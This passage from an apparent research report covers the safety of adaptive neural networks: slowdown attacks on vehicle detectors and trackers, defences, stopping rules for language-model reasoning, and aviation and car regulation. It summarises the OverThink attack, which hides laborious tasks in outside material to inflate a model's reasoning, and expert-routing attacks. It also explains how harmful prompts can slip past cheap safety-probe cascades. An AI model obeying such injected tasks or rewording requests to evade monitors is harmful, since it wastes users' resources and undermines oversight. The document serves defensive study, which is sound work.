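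Cleaning also made the system worse on normal images. The strongest settings lowered the small model's accuracy by up to 6.1 percentage points. They also raised the share of images sent to the cloud by up to 7.5 percentage points, because the small model was less confident about images that cleaning had degraded.

#### Monitoring exits and activity

A system can record how often inputs take an early exit and raise an alarm when the rate drops. Hong and colleagues suggest flagging users whose inputs bypass the early exits unusually often. A system can also monitor activation sparsity, the share of zeros among the values a network computes, because some attacks reduce this share so that hardware can skip less work.

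Both kinds of monitoring take little compute and leave the predictions unchanged, but neither can distinguish an attack from a difficult scene. In the pedestrian detector, a car waiting at a busy crossing could easily produce ten full-path frames in a row, because consecutive frames resemble each other. Normally 30 percent of frames take the full path, so if frames were independent, the probability of ten in a row would be 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million, and an alarm after ten would be a good sign of an attack.

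An online service can block a suspicious user, but a car has to keep processing its camera images. If the alarm makes the car slow down or stop, an attacker can slow or stop the car by setting off the alarm.

### A defence that used less energy

Defences usually add work, but whether they do depends partly on the hardware. In *Benchmarking the Energy Cost of Assurance in Neuromorphic Edge Robotics*, Kaczmarek (2026) measured a defended network that used less energy than the undefended one. It was a spiking neural network, whose neurons exchange brief pulses, and it ran on the BrainChip Akida AKD1000, a neuromorphic chip that computes mainly when a pulse arrives. The chip's energy use therefore depends on how active the network is.

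The network's task was to detect faults in simulated sensor data from a lunar rover. Kaczmarek added three defences one after another and measured how often two attacks made the network classify a fault as normal operation. One attack used calculated changes to the input signal, and the other shifted the timing of the pulses at random.

| Configuration | Energy per inference | Success of calculated changes | Success of timing shifts |
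|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 48.2 µJ | 82.1% | 75.8% |
| Input encoding that tolerates small timing shifts | 51.4 µJ | 45.9% | 35.0% |
| Also firing thresholds that rise after each pulse | 49.8 µJ | 32.1% | 30.2% |
| Also slower learning in unstable connections | 45.1 µJ | 18.7% | 25.1% |

The first defence raised energy use by about 7 percent. But using all three defences lowered it by 6 percent compared with using none, because the network produced fewer pulses. The time on the chip rose slightly, from 1.1 to 1.2 ms, and the network detected faults about as well as before.

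The experiment used attacks meant to cause wrong predictions rather than raise energy use, so it doesn't show that the defences would stop a slowdown attack. Gu and colleagues describe a slowdown attack on spiking networks that raised the number of operations by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6 while leaving at least 98 percent of predictions unchanged. An increase that large would far outweigh a 6 percent saving. Kaczmarek tested only one chip and only digital attacks, and notes that an ordinary processor would probably not save energy in the same way, because it performs most of the operations even when neurons are inactive.

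### What the running time reveals

Variable running time can also leak information. Anyone who can time the pedestrian detector can tell whether the exit's prediction was confident, because the response takes 8 ms if it was and 22 ms if it wasn't. In a medical application, a slow response might reveal that a patient's scan was unusual.

Timing can also help an attacker prepare other attacks. In *GateDrain*, the attacker who saw only the routing decisions needed to know whether each image had gone to the cloud. The gap between 1.30 and 27.4 ms might reveal this, although the researchers did not test whether delays on a real network would hide it. Gu and colleagues cite an attack that used only processing time to find images that a network misclassifies.

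The simplest remedy is to hold back every result until the full path would have finished. The pedestrian detector would then always respond after 22 ms. It would still save energy on easy frames, but it would no longer respond to them faster. Someone who could measure its power consumption might still tell the easy frames from the hard ones.

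## When does slower inference become a system failure?

Slower inference becomes a system failure when results arrive too late to use and the system can't carry on safely without them. The slowdown alone isn't enough to predict this, because one network may miss its deadline when it takes 1.5 times as long, while another may take five times as long and still meet its deadline.

### From a slower stage to a missed deadline

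In their survey of slowdown attacks, Gu and colleagues give a simple model of a system whose stages run one after another. Suppose one stage normally takes a share f of the total time T and then becomes A times slower, while the other stages take as long as before. The whole system becomes slower by a factor of

1 + f(A − 1)

and misses a deadline D only if

A > 1 + (D/T − 1) / f

In the invented example, the car's pipeline takes 24.2 ms on average and the pedestrian detector accounts for 12.2 ms of that, so f is 0.504. If an attacker or a long run of difficult scenes forces every frame onto the full path, the detector takes 22 ms, or 1.80 times its average. This exceeds the maximum slowdown of 1.72 that the formula gives for a 33 ms deadline. The total rises to 34 ms, so every frame is 1 ms late. Because the formula uses average times, it does not show that 30 percent of frames were late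 even before the slowdown.

As shown earlier, the full path just meets the deadline if the exit branch takes 1 ms instead of 2 ms. The table compares the two versions when every frame takes the full path.

| | 2 ms exit branch | 1 ms exit branch |
|---|---|---|
| Normal mean time of the pipeline, T | 24.2 ms | 23.2 ms |
| Detector's share, f | 0.504 | 0.483 |
| Slowdown of the detector, A | 1.80 | 1.88 |
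| Largest slowdown that meets the deadline | 1.72 | 1.88 |
| Total time per frame | 34 ms | 33 ms |

The version with the shorter branch slows down by a larger factor but still meets its deadline, with no time to spare. It loses its savings, since the detector now takes 21 ms per frame instead of 11.2 ms, 1 ms more than the static detector. A high value of A can simply mean that the network normally saves a lot.

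DeeAD, the driving model that checks its plan against a reference path, has the same weakness. The static model took 381 ms in tests by Hu and colleagues, which would meet a 400 ms deadline. An attacker who prevented early exits could push DeeAD to 440 ms, which would miss it.

### Six conditions for a failure

Gu and colleagues list six conditions that determine whether a slowdown becomes a failure. The formula already includes two of them, the slow stage's share of total time and how far that stage can slow down compared with the time to spare. The other four are existing limits on the work, delays that build up, resources that several users share, and what the system does with a late result.

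#### The slow stage's share of the time

After a detector finds the objects in a frame, a tracker matches them with objects from earlier frames so that the car can follow each pedestrian over time. In *SlowTrack*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) altered camera images so that the detector reported many objects that weren't there, which gave the tracker far more to match. According to the survey, this made tracking 453.8 times slower on average, but the whole perception system only 28.4 times slower. By the formula, tracking would normally have taken about 6 percent of the total time.

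The effect also depends on the hardware and software. In *TrackShield*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the same attack on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots and vehicles. It made tracking 43 times slower and the whole pipeline 4.5 times slower.

An attacker may be able to choose which stage to slow down. *AESOP* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026) attacks systems in which one network's output decides which other networks run. In one traffic-monitoring system, a detector sends images of people to a face-recognition network and images of cars to a number-plate network. The number-plate network performs about 32 times as many operations, so the attack makes the detector report cars.

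Across five simpler systems, this approach multiplied the number of operations by up to 2,407, compared with at most 117 for attacks that ignored the later stages. But in a smart-home system, 870 times as many operations only doubled the running time, because most of that time was spent running a language model whose input stayed short. The networks in these five systems had untrained weights, so the figures show how routing can multiply work but not how much a finished product would slow down.

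#### How far the stage can slow down

An adaptive network is slowest when it runs its full path, but how much an attack can slow a tracker depends on how many false objects the detector can report. Gu and colleagues cite an attack called TrackFlood, which made faint changes to the images. It made one pipeline 1.09 to 1.47 times slower, but the pipeline still met its 33 ms deadline. Changes four times as strong made a pipeline with a different tracker up to 13.54 times slower, and it missed every deadline.

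#### Limits that turn delay into lost data

If a system limits its work or waiting time, an attack may cause missing results instead of late ones. Li and colleagues tested this on a version of the traffic-monitoring system with fully trained networks. The attack raised the number of plate-reading runs from 6 to 9,315 and cut throughput from 0.578 images per second to 0.006, or one image every 167 seconds.

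Raising the detector's confidence threshold from 0.25 to 0.5 increased this only to 0.009, because the attack produces false cars with high confidence. Adding batch processing raised it to 0.018. Limiting the length of the queues between the networks restored throughput, but only because the system silently discarded 96.7 percent of the detections, which an operator monitoring only speed would have missed.

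#### Delays that build up

Suppose one processor in the invented car runs the whole pipeline and never drops a frame. The camera delivers a frame every 33.3 ms, but during an attack each takes 34 ms to process. The backlog grows by about 20 ms per second, so after five seconds the results are 100 ms older than they should be. The delay continues for some time after the attack stops.

A tracker's workload can grow even if the detector limits the number of objects per frame, because the tracker keeps lost objects for a while in case they reappear from behind an obstacle. SlowTrack exploits this by making false objects appear in one part of the image after another, returning to each part before the tracker deletes the objects there. If the detector can report 500 objects per frame and the tracker keeps lost ones for 30 frames, the tracker may have to hold 15,000 objects and make 7.5 million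 comparisons per frame. On the Jetson, the attack raised the average number of objects held from 20.5 to 1,678.

#### Resources that several users share

When users share a computer, an attack can slow everyone else's requests. In *GateDrain*, Gu and colleagues simulated a shared cloud model, using processing times measured on a GPU. Fifty clients each submitted one image per second, and their devices normally passed 46 percent of the images to the cloud. The cloud therefore normally received 23 images per second and could process about 36.5.

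If half of the clients are attackers who force all their images to the cloud, 36.5 images arrive there per second, and the cloud has no spare capacity. The 99th percentile of honest clients' response times rises more than tenfold, from 166 to 1,737 ms. Yet each attacker only about doubles its own use of the cloud and sends no extra requests. With other arrival patterns, the increase is 2.3- to 12.8-fold. The effect would be much smaller on a cloud with more spare capacity.

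#### What the system does with a late result

In *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, Xu, Ganguli and colleagues describe several ways designers can handle a missed deadline. The controller can repeat its last command or output zero. The scheduler can stop the late computation, or let it finish and skip the next one.

The invented car's results are only 1 ms late, but the effect depends heavily on how the scheduler handles late computations. If it stops every one, the car gets no new results while the attack lasts. If it instead lets each computation finish and skips the next frame, the car still gets a result from every second frame.

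Xu and colleagues argue that a missed deadline is not always a failure. They judge safety by how far the vehicle strays from its intended path, and allow some misses, such as up to three in a row. Under such a rule, an attack is more dangerous than the same number of scattered misses because it can make every result late for seconds at a time.

Ma and colleagues tested the consequences of their SlowTrack attack in a simulator, using the driving software Baidu Apollo. They report that the car crashed in about 95 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for earlier attacks on the detector alone, although the paper's introduction gives SlowTrack's rate as 70 percent. The tests covered two driving scenarios, and the attacker knew the detector's weights. A car that stopped safely when its results were late might have avoided these crashes.

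### Would the attacks work on a real car?

In *Latency NMS Attacks*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2025) give reasons to doubt it. They developed a test framework called EVADE and applied it to four published attacks on non-maximum suppression, the step that removes overlapping boxes. One came from *Overload* (2023), which had reported that detection under attack took 11 to 13 times as long on a Jetson NX.

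According to Gu and colleagues, the study covered 15 versions of the YOLO detector, seven hardware platforms and three image collections. The attacks did not transfer from one YOLO version or size to another, so an attacker would have to know exactly which detector the car uses. Two of the attacks each apply a single pattern to all images, and these patterns stopped working even when the researchers switched from one set of driving images to another.

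According to the study, the attacks can delay a detector by at most 100 to 500 ms if suppression runs on a GPU. Each detector caps the number of boxes it passes on for suppression, and this cap fell from 25,000 in YOLOv5 to 8,000 in YOLOv8. When suppression ran on a CPU, the attacks could cause delays of 2 seconds under the older cap, but less than 500 ms under the newer one.

These results are good evidence that published slowdown figures apply only to the tested detector and settings, but weaker evidence that cars are safe. Monteuuis and colleagues timed suppression with artificial sets of boxes instead of running every attack on every platform, and EVADE did not cover attacks on trackers. A limit of 100 ms is also far longer than the 21 ms available to the hypothetical detector.

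*SlowPerception* (2024), one of the projected-pattern attacks mentioned earlier, overloaded a tracker through a camera. In recordings from a moving vehicle, the tracker held 1,918 objects on average, and a car at 15 m/s would travel almost 38 m during the 2.5-second delay. But the crashes linked to this attack happened in a simulator, where the collision rate was 97 percent, according to the survey.

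### Where to put a limit on the work

A work budget is a hard limit on how much work a compute-heavy stage accepts. It applies to every input, so the system doesn't have to recognise an attack. A limit on the results that leave the stage usually comes too late to save that stage any work.

If a detector passes 8,000 boxes to non-maximum suppression, checking every pair would take about 32 million comparisons. Keeping only the 500 boxes with the highest confidence before suppression would reduce that to about 125,000. Processing all 8,000 and then outputting only the best ten would still take about 32 million.

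Monteuuis and colleagues tested a limit of the second kind by lowering the maximum output from 300 boxes to 10. Under attack, the detector then output 6 to 8 boxes instead of 152 to 300. Gu and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that suppression ran faster. The limit does reduce work for the next stage, the tracker, which receives at most ten new objects per frame. But the limit would also discard real pedestrians at any crossing with more than ten people and vehicles in view.

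A developer could limit how often an adaptive network's inputs continue past the early exit. If the hypothetical detector let at most three of every ten frames continue, its average time could not exceed 12.2 ms, but those three frames would still take 22 ms each and miss the deadline. This limit protects the battery, but meeting the deadline requires a limit on each frame's processing time. During an attack, the detector would also have to use the early exit's low-confidence answer for the other seven frames.

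### TrackShield

*TrackShield* is the survey's first direct evidence that limiting the work entering a stage can stop a published slowdown attack. The defence runs inside ByteTrack, a tracker that compares stored objects with new detections in three rounds. Before each round, the defence caps the number of stored objects and the number of detections at about the highest seen in normal video. In the main test, the caps were 24 stored objects and 20 detections in the first round, 4 and 19 in the second, and 2 and 4 in the third. With these caps, the tracker makes at most 564 comparisons per frame, however many detections it receives.

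TrackShield also monitors the tracker for unusual numbers of objects. When it finds an unusual number, it limits how many new objects the tracker may add. If at least three of the last five frames are unusual, it also deletes objects that are new or poorly matched. The table shows the results on the Jetson, with and without SlowTrack.

| Condition | Objects held, mean | Tracking time, mean | Frames over 50 ms |
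|---|---|---|---|
| Normal video, no defence | 20.5 | 3.3 ms | 0% |
| Normal video, full defence | 20.5 | 4.4 ms | 0% |
| Attack, no defence | 1,678 | 139.9 ms | 100% |
| Attack, monitoring and deletion only | 365 | 44.2 ms | 100% |
| Attack, limits on comparisons only | 490 | 12.6 ms | 79.6% |
| Attack, full defence | 1.8 | 6.3 ms | 0.7% |

The deadline was 50 ms because the pipeline took more than 33 ms even without an attack. The limits on comparisons removed most of the extra tracking time, but the pipeline met its deadline reliably only when the defence also deleted objects.

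The defended tracker met the deadline but produced almost no useful output. In a separate accuracy test under attack, it missed 12,047 of 12,075 real objects, while the undefended tracker missed 8,263 and reported 189,508 false ones. A nearly empty list of objects looks like an empty road, so the car's planner needs a signal that the tracker has failed. The system could use the limits as a warning, since at least one took effect on every attacked frame, but they also took effect on 11 percent of normal frames in the accuracy test.

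On normal video, the defence increased the number of missed objects from 3,860 to 4,007. When set to be most sensitive to anomalies, it treated almost every normal frame as an attack and missed 9,938 objects.

A limit protects only the stage where it applies. With another tracker, which also compares objects' appearance, TrackShield reduced tracking time under attack from 26.65 seconds to 10.94. Nearly all of the remaining time was spent analysing appearance, which happens before the limit takes effect. The researchers did not test an attack redesigned to target such unprotected steps. Gu and colleagues' survey found no defence that limits an attack's effects across a whole system.

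### Who pays for the limits

*GateDrain* proposes a defence called Bounded Escalation, which limits how many images the cloud accepts. Each client has its own allowance, and logged-in clients get reserved places in the queue and go first. An optional overall cap applies to clients who haven't logged in. If the cloud refuses an image, the client uses the answer its device has already computed.

The overall cap is necessary because an attacker can pretend to be many clients. In the simulation, 25 attackers posed as 250 clients, so each one stayed within its allowance. The table gives the 99th percentile of response times for honest clients, counting only the images that the cloud accepted.

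| Defence | Logged-in clients | All honest clients | Refused images from honest clients not logged in |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,738 ms | 1,738 ms | 0.8% |
| Priority for logged-in clients only | 77 ms | 5,262 ms | 0.8% |
| Bounded Escalation without the overall cap | 77 ms | 1,600 ms | 2.8% |
| Bounded Escalation with the overall cap | 72 ms | 85 ms | 52.1% |

With the overall cap, the system is fast again for everyone whose images it accepts, but it refuses more than half of the images from honest clients who haven't logged in. Gu and colleagues estimate that accuracy for all honest clients falls from 89.7 to 85.5 percent, because the small model on the device has to handle more of the difficult images. Some other cap settings refused fewer images from honest clients.

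A car can't divide its camera images into trusted and untrusted ones, so any limit on difficult frames applies equally to an attacker's poster and a crowded crossing.

### When the fallback becomes the target

A late or missing result should trigger a fallback, such as braking to a stop, but an attacker can then try to trigger that fallback. If the invented car brakes whenever a result misses its deadline, an attacker could stop it by making each frame 1 ms late, without causing a wrong prediction. A sudden stop on a motorway can cause a crash, and repeated stops make the car useless.

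Attackers can cause a system failure without slowing inference. Gu and colleagues describe an attack on robots that follow spoken instructions, in which short phrases that sounded like safety warnings made the robots halt in up to 98.3 percent of attempts. They also warn that attackers can deliberately trigger refusals in systems that refuse to answer when a prediction fails a reliability check.

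A developer can make the fallback harder to trigger by waiting for several late results in a row, but the car keeps moving in the meantime. At 15 m/s and 30 frames per second, the car travels 5 m during ten late frames. Alternatively, the car could slow down gradually. A slower car needs less distance to stop and can tolerate older results, so a small delay would reduce its speed without bringing it to a halt.

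If a network with early exits can run its full path within the deadline, its fallback is also protected from this attack. A tracker has no such fixed path, so the developer has to limit how much work the tracker does and decide what the car should do when that limit excludes real objects.

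## Does the same trade-off arise in language models?

The same trade-off arises in language models, and their running time varies far more than an early-exit classifier's. Stopping early can lead to wrong answers, and an attacker can multiply the computation needed for a single request without changing the answer.

### Where the computation varies

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and each new token needs another pass through the network. Reasoning models also write out intermediate steps, which the user often can't see, before they start the answer.

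| What varies | What determines it | The most work possible |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the answer | When the model produces an end signal | The configured token limit |
| Tokens of reasoning | The same, or a separate stopping rule | The configured token limit |
| Layers per token | Confidence at an early exit | All layers |
| Experts per token | A router in each mixture-of-experts layer | Usually a fixed number, but many tokens can go to the same experts |
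| Small or large model | A router, or the small model's confidence | Both models |

Language models differ from early-exit classifiers mainly in the first two rows. A classifier has a fixed number of layers, so the invented pedestrian detector never takes more than 1.8 times its mean running time. A language model keeps generating until it produces the end signal or reaches a limit set by the developer. If a typical answer takes 200 tokens and the limit is 20,000, an answer that reaches the limit takes 100 times as many steps. Later steps also take longer because each step requires more computation as the text grows, as Gu and colleagues note in their survey.

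### Stopping at an early layer

When a language model exits early, it does so separately for each token. A wrong token then becomes part of the text the model uses to compute all later tokens.

*Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* found that early layers were often overconfident in wrong answers and produced very poor text. When the model could exit at any layer, no confidence threshold preserved accuracy. The researchers therefore allowed exits only from layer 16 of 32, so the model can skip at most half of the layers. The pattern held in all four models and eight classification tasks, but other applications may need a different cut-off.

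Later layers can also reduce accuracy. When a prompt contained wrongly labelled examples, accuracy peaked at an intermediate layer and then fell as deeper layers picked up the false pattern. The study therefore measures errors against the same model's answer without any examples or documents. If no layer is confident enough, the system drops the examples or documents and runs the model again on the question alone, so these requests take longest.

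In a test with misleading and helpful passages, the system ignored 3.0 percent of the misleading ones and 0.9 percent of the helpful ones. When it ignored a misleading passage, the new answer was better than the early-exit answer on 71 percent of questions.

The guarantee covers the average over all prompts, so gains from helpful context can offset losses from misleading context, just as an average can hide missed pedestrians. In some tests, the risk on prompts with wrong examples exceeded the limit even when the researchers didn't count the gains.

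### Stopping the reasoning

Reasoning models often continue after they could have given the correct answer. They can also use their whole budget on a problem they will never solve. Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Thinking*, address both kinds of waste. After each paragraph of reasoning, their system measures how confident the model would be if it had to answer now. Reasoning stops if the confidence reaches an upper threshold, or if it is at or below a lower threshold that rises as the model uses up its budget:

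λ₋ = l + (u − l) / (1 + exp(−c(ω − sB)))

Here ω is the number of tokens used so far and B is the budget. The threshold rises from about l to about u, c sets how steeply it rises, and s is the fraction of the budget at which it is halfway between l and u. With l = 0, u = 0.9 and s = 0.5, a model that has used half its budget needs a confidence above 0.45 to continue.

The upper threshold's risk is the share of questions on which the model stops with a confident but wrong answer. The lower threshold's risk is how often the model gives up on a question it would have solved. The method sets both thresholds from held-out questions, using the high-probability form of risk control described earlier.

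Two thresholds are also useful for safety. Unlike the stopping rule by Kubaty and colleagues, *Conformal Thinking* distinguishes questions the model answers confidently from those that seem hopeless, so a system can give the confident answers and start a fallback for the hopeless questions.

Wang and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on 1,011 problems from a US mathematics competition. They calibrated on only 50 problems and repeated the test with 40 random splits. On the remaining problems, the risk often exceeded the limit when they chose thresholds without correcting for the small sample, but stayed below it when they applied the correction.

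The benefit of the lower threshold depends on how many questions the model can't solve. When three-quarters of the questions were solvable, the upper threshold alone gave most of the saving. When half or more were unsolvable, many runs never reached the upper threshold and used the entire budget. Adding the lower threshold in these cases saved tokens at similar accuracy.

The guarantee assumes that both risks change steadily with the thresholds, and that adding the lower threshold doesn't increase the risk from the upper one. The lower threshold worked less well when the researchers calibrated it on short reasoning and tested it on long reasoning. They tested only mathematics and science questions, because current confidence measures don't work well for less structured answers.

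A stopping rule doesn't help if a hard token budget runs out before the model is confident. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) describes a method for this case. After a single run, the method uses the probabilities of the answer's tokens to decide whether to submit the answer. This limits the average rate of wrong submissions, but the user sometimes gets no answer.

### Does shorter reasoning make models less safe?

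In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested whether models recognise harmful requests better when they reason for longer. They gave four open-weight models 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones, cut the reasoning off at different points, and generated eight final answers from each point.

After the first 20 percent of the reasoning, the eight answers nearly always agreed on whether to refuse. Cutting the remaining 80 percent would therefore rarely have changed whether these models refused. A simple classifier could predict the outcome even earlier, from the model's internal state at the first reasoning token, with a balanced accuracy of 76 to 88 percent.

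Switching reasoning off completely had a larger effect, changing the usual outcome for 3 to 30 percent of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. With reasoning on, three of the four models complied more often with both harmful and harmless prompts, and the fourth refused both more often, so no model handled both types better.

More reasoning does help when the harmful aim isn't stated openly. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) found that models refused more often at higher reasoning effort when they had to infer the aim from a long text, although they still gave some unsafe answers. The two results are compatible because a model can recognise an openly harmful request before it starts reasoning but may have to work out a hidden one. A developer who shortens reasoning therefore needs to test refusals on both kinds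 of request.

### Attacks on reasoning length

*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on models that read web pages, documents or code from outside sources. The attacker hides an unrelated but laborious task in the material. The model works on this task during its reasoning and still answers the user's question, so the user may notice only a delay or a higher bill. The table shows the results for o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI.

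| Task | Reasoning tokens, normally | Under attack | Increase | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a short passage | 160 | 7,440 | 46 times | 100% → 100% |
| Questions about current facts | 570 | 7,150 | 13 times | 91% → 95% |
| Locating objects in a story | 720 | 7,320 | 10 times | 34% → 30% |
| Assigning people to teams | 1,180 | 7,540 | 6 times | 56% → 64% |
| Murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6 times | 74% → 72% |

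The attack added between 6,400 and 7,300 tokens on every task. The increase reached 46-fold mainly because the model normally needs few tokens for short passages. An operator estimating the extra cost therefore needs to know the number of added tokens, not just the multiple.

Newer models were not more resistant. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7 from early 2025. The attack also worked on coding agents. The increase there ranged from 1.1 to 12.7 times, and the finished programs still passed all their tests.

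Kumar and colleagues tried three commercial and open-source attack detectors, and none flagged the hidden tasks. Paraphrasing the outside material before the model reads it reduced reasoning to between 0.5 and 1.5 times its normal length, but also lowered accuracy from 60 percent without an attack to between 40 and 50 percent. Another option is to set the reasoning effort from the user's question alone, so that the outside material can't influence it.

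### Attacks on expert routing

Large mixture-of-experts models usually spread their experts over several GPUs. All the GPUs have to finish a layer before any can start the next, so the busiest one determines how long the layer takes. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *RepetitionCurse* that certain unusual prompts send almost all tokens to the same few experts.

Mixtral-8x7B has eight experts per layer and sends each token to two of them. If each of eight GPUs holds one expert, each normally processes about a quarter of the tokens. When all tokens go to the same two experts, two GPUs process every token and the other six wait. The total number of operations stays the same, but those two GPUs each do four times their normal work.

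On the researchers' own eight-GPU server, the time to the first output token rose to as much as 2.48 times normal when every request was malicious, and to 1.61 times when half were. Honest users whose requests are in the same batch wait just as long.

On a commercial service, Mixtral-8x7B took 25.8 seconds on average to respond to the attack prompts and 5.3 seconds for ordinary prompts of the same length. The ratio is 4.9, and the lower end of its 95 percent confidence interval is 3.06. Routing can at most quadruple the busiest GPU's work, so other delays probably contributed to the average. The researchers couldn't see how the service ran the model.

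Placing the vulnerable experts on different GPUs reduces the imbalance in some models, but according to Huang and colleagues, it doesn't help when each token uses very few experts or the model runs on many GPUs.

### What a token limit can and can't do

A token limit caps the length of generation, which bounds the computation one request can use. But a limit high enough for difficult questions also lets an attack use many tokens. On problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, o1 used 6,259 reasoning tokens on average. A limit that let it finish most of those problems would hardly have shortened the attacks in the table.

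A tight limit can cut the model off before it answers. Kumar and colleagues warn that users may then pay for an incomplete or empty response.

Limiting a model's output doesn't limit the computation needed to process the prompt. Huang and colleagues capped the output at one token in their test of commercial services, and the attack still worked. A provider also has to limit the length of prompts and balance the load between GPUs. An agent can call a model many times for one task, so it needs a limit on the whole task as well as on each call. A token limit still doesn't guarantee that a response will meet a deadline, because the time per token depends on the length of the text and on other users' requests.

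### Safety classifiers that check most prompts cheaply

Many providers use a separate classifier to detect harmful requests. Running a large language model as the classifier on every prompt takes a lot of compute, and most prompts are harmless. A linear probe needs much less compute. It calculates a weighted sum of the main model's internal activations and converts it into a probability that the prompt is harmful.

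*Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) extends the probe with up to four further terms that capture interactions between activations. The system adds a term for a prompt only while its estimated probability of harm lies between τ and 1 − τ. With τ = 0.1, a prompt that scores 0.04 on the linear probe is classified as harmless, one that scores 0.95 is classified as harmful, and one that scores 0.4 goes on to the next term.

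The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts that a classifier finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. On a difficult set of test prompts, using all the terms raised the score by 0.04 to 1.35 points over the linear probe, depending on the language model. With suitable values of τ, the cascade often performed about as well as the full classifier while using, on average, only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe.

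The F1 score doesn't show which stage missed a harmful prompt, although this determines how much a better later stage could help. If the probe confidently clears a harmful prompt, no later stage ever checks it. Write a for the share of harmful prompts that the probe clears, b for the share it passes on and m for the share of those that the later stage misses. Then

miss rate = a + b × m

The miss rate can't fall below a, even if the later stage is perfect.

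Suppose a service receives 1,000 harmful prompts among many harmless ones. A probe uses 1 unit of compute per prompt, and a large classifier uses 100. The large classifier misses 10 percent of the harmful prompts it receives. The probe clears any prompt that scores below a threshold, and the table compares two thresholds.

| | Clears below 0.1 | Clears below 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts the probe clears | 30 | 10 |
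| Harmful prompts passed on | 200 | 220 |
| Of these, missed by the large classifier | 20 | 22 |
| Total miss rate | 5.0% | 3.2% |
| Miss rate with a perfect large classifier | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Share of all prompts passed on | 5% | 20% |
| Mean cost per prompt | 6 units | 21 units |

A stricter rule for clearing prompts lowers the minimum share of harmful prompts the system misses but raises the cost, just as a higher exit threshold makes an image classifier safer but slower. The developer doesn't have to be equally strict about flagging prompts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses one threshold for clearing and another for flagging, and sends prompts that score between them to a more expensive language model.

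In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4 determines which exchanges go to a separate classifier. The system then averages the two scores, so a probe score that is too low can still contribute to a miss even when the exchange reaches the classifier. A better probe lowers the minimum miss rate the system can achieve, and this probe was nearly as robust to attacks as the separate classifiers.

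When a single probe runs before the large classifier, a developer can use risk control to limit the floor by calibrating only on harmful prompts, as with the hidden pedestrians. However, people who want harmful answers reword their prompts to get past the probe, so future prompts may not resemble the calibration data.

The large classifier's results can't show these misses, because it never receives the prompts that the probe clears. A provider can look for misses by also sending the classifier a random sample of cleared prompts, but the sample has to be large because few cleared prompts are harmful.

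## What do safety rules for aircraft and cars require?

As of December 2026, the most detailed texts on neural networks in aircraft and cars are guidance, voluntary standards and drafts, not laws. Developers who follow them must limit the network's running time, check that limit on the real hardware and test the outputs in difficult conditions. The same requirements apply to adaptive networks, but the texts contain little guidance specific to early exits or skipped layers.

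### Laws, standards and guidance

Developers must obey the law, but standards, which industry committees write, are voluntary. Guidance explains what evidence an authority expects. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which approves aircraft designs in the EU, already applies its guidance on machine learning to some projects through special conditions. These are extra requirements for technology that the normal rules don't cover.

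Most of this guidance is in EASA's *Concept Paper*, Issue 2, which EASA describes as a first set of usable objectives and not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, are writing a joint standard called ED-324/ARP6983. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, recommends that European and US authorities both accept this standard, so that manufacturers don't have to prove the same thing twice.

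| Text | Type | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | In force since August 2024, with duties for high-risk systems postponed |
| EASA's proposal NPA 2025-07 | Proposed rules | Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded in September |
| EASA *Concept Paper*, Issue 2 | Guidance | Published in March 2024 |
| EASA *Concept Paper*, Proposed Issue 3 | Draft guidance | Published in June 2026, comments closed in August |
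| ED-324/ARP6983 | Industry standard for aviation | Draft, planned for 31 December 2026 |
| ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 | Standards for cars | Published |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Specification for AI in cars | Published in December 2024, due for revision |

The joint aviation standard is late. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target and reported about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft. According to EASA (2026), the third issue of the *Concept Paper* will add reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that can operate with nobody present.

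### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Developers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Systems must also cope with errors and faults, and the Act suggests backup or fail-safe plans for doing so. The article sets no minimum accuracy and no limit on running time.

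It also requires systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. "Performance" can reasonably include running time, so this duty probably covers a slowdown attack that leaves every prediction correct. The article's example of a hostile input is narrower, because it describes inputs designed to cause a model to make a mistake.

These duties apply to aircraft and cars only indirectly. EASA (2026) explains that Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's main aviation law. Future aviation rules must therefore take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. The Act amends the laws on vehicle approval in the same way.

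EASA's proposed response to those requirements, NPA 2025-07, contains general specifications for systems that assist people or work with them under supervision. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that a second proposal will apply these specifications to particular areas of aviation.

An amendment to the AI Act, published in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products, 2 August 2028. Neither date applies directly to cars or aircraft, because their own rules have to adopt the Act's requirements first.

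### A variable path is not online learning

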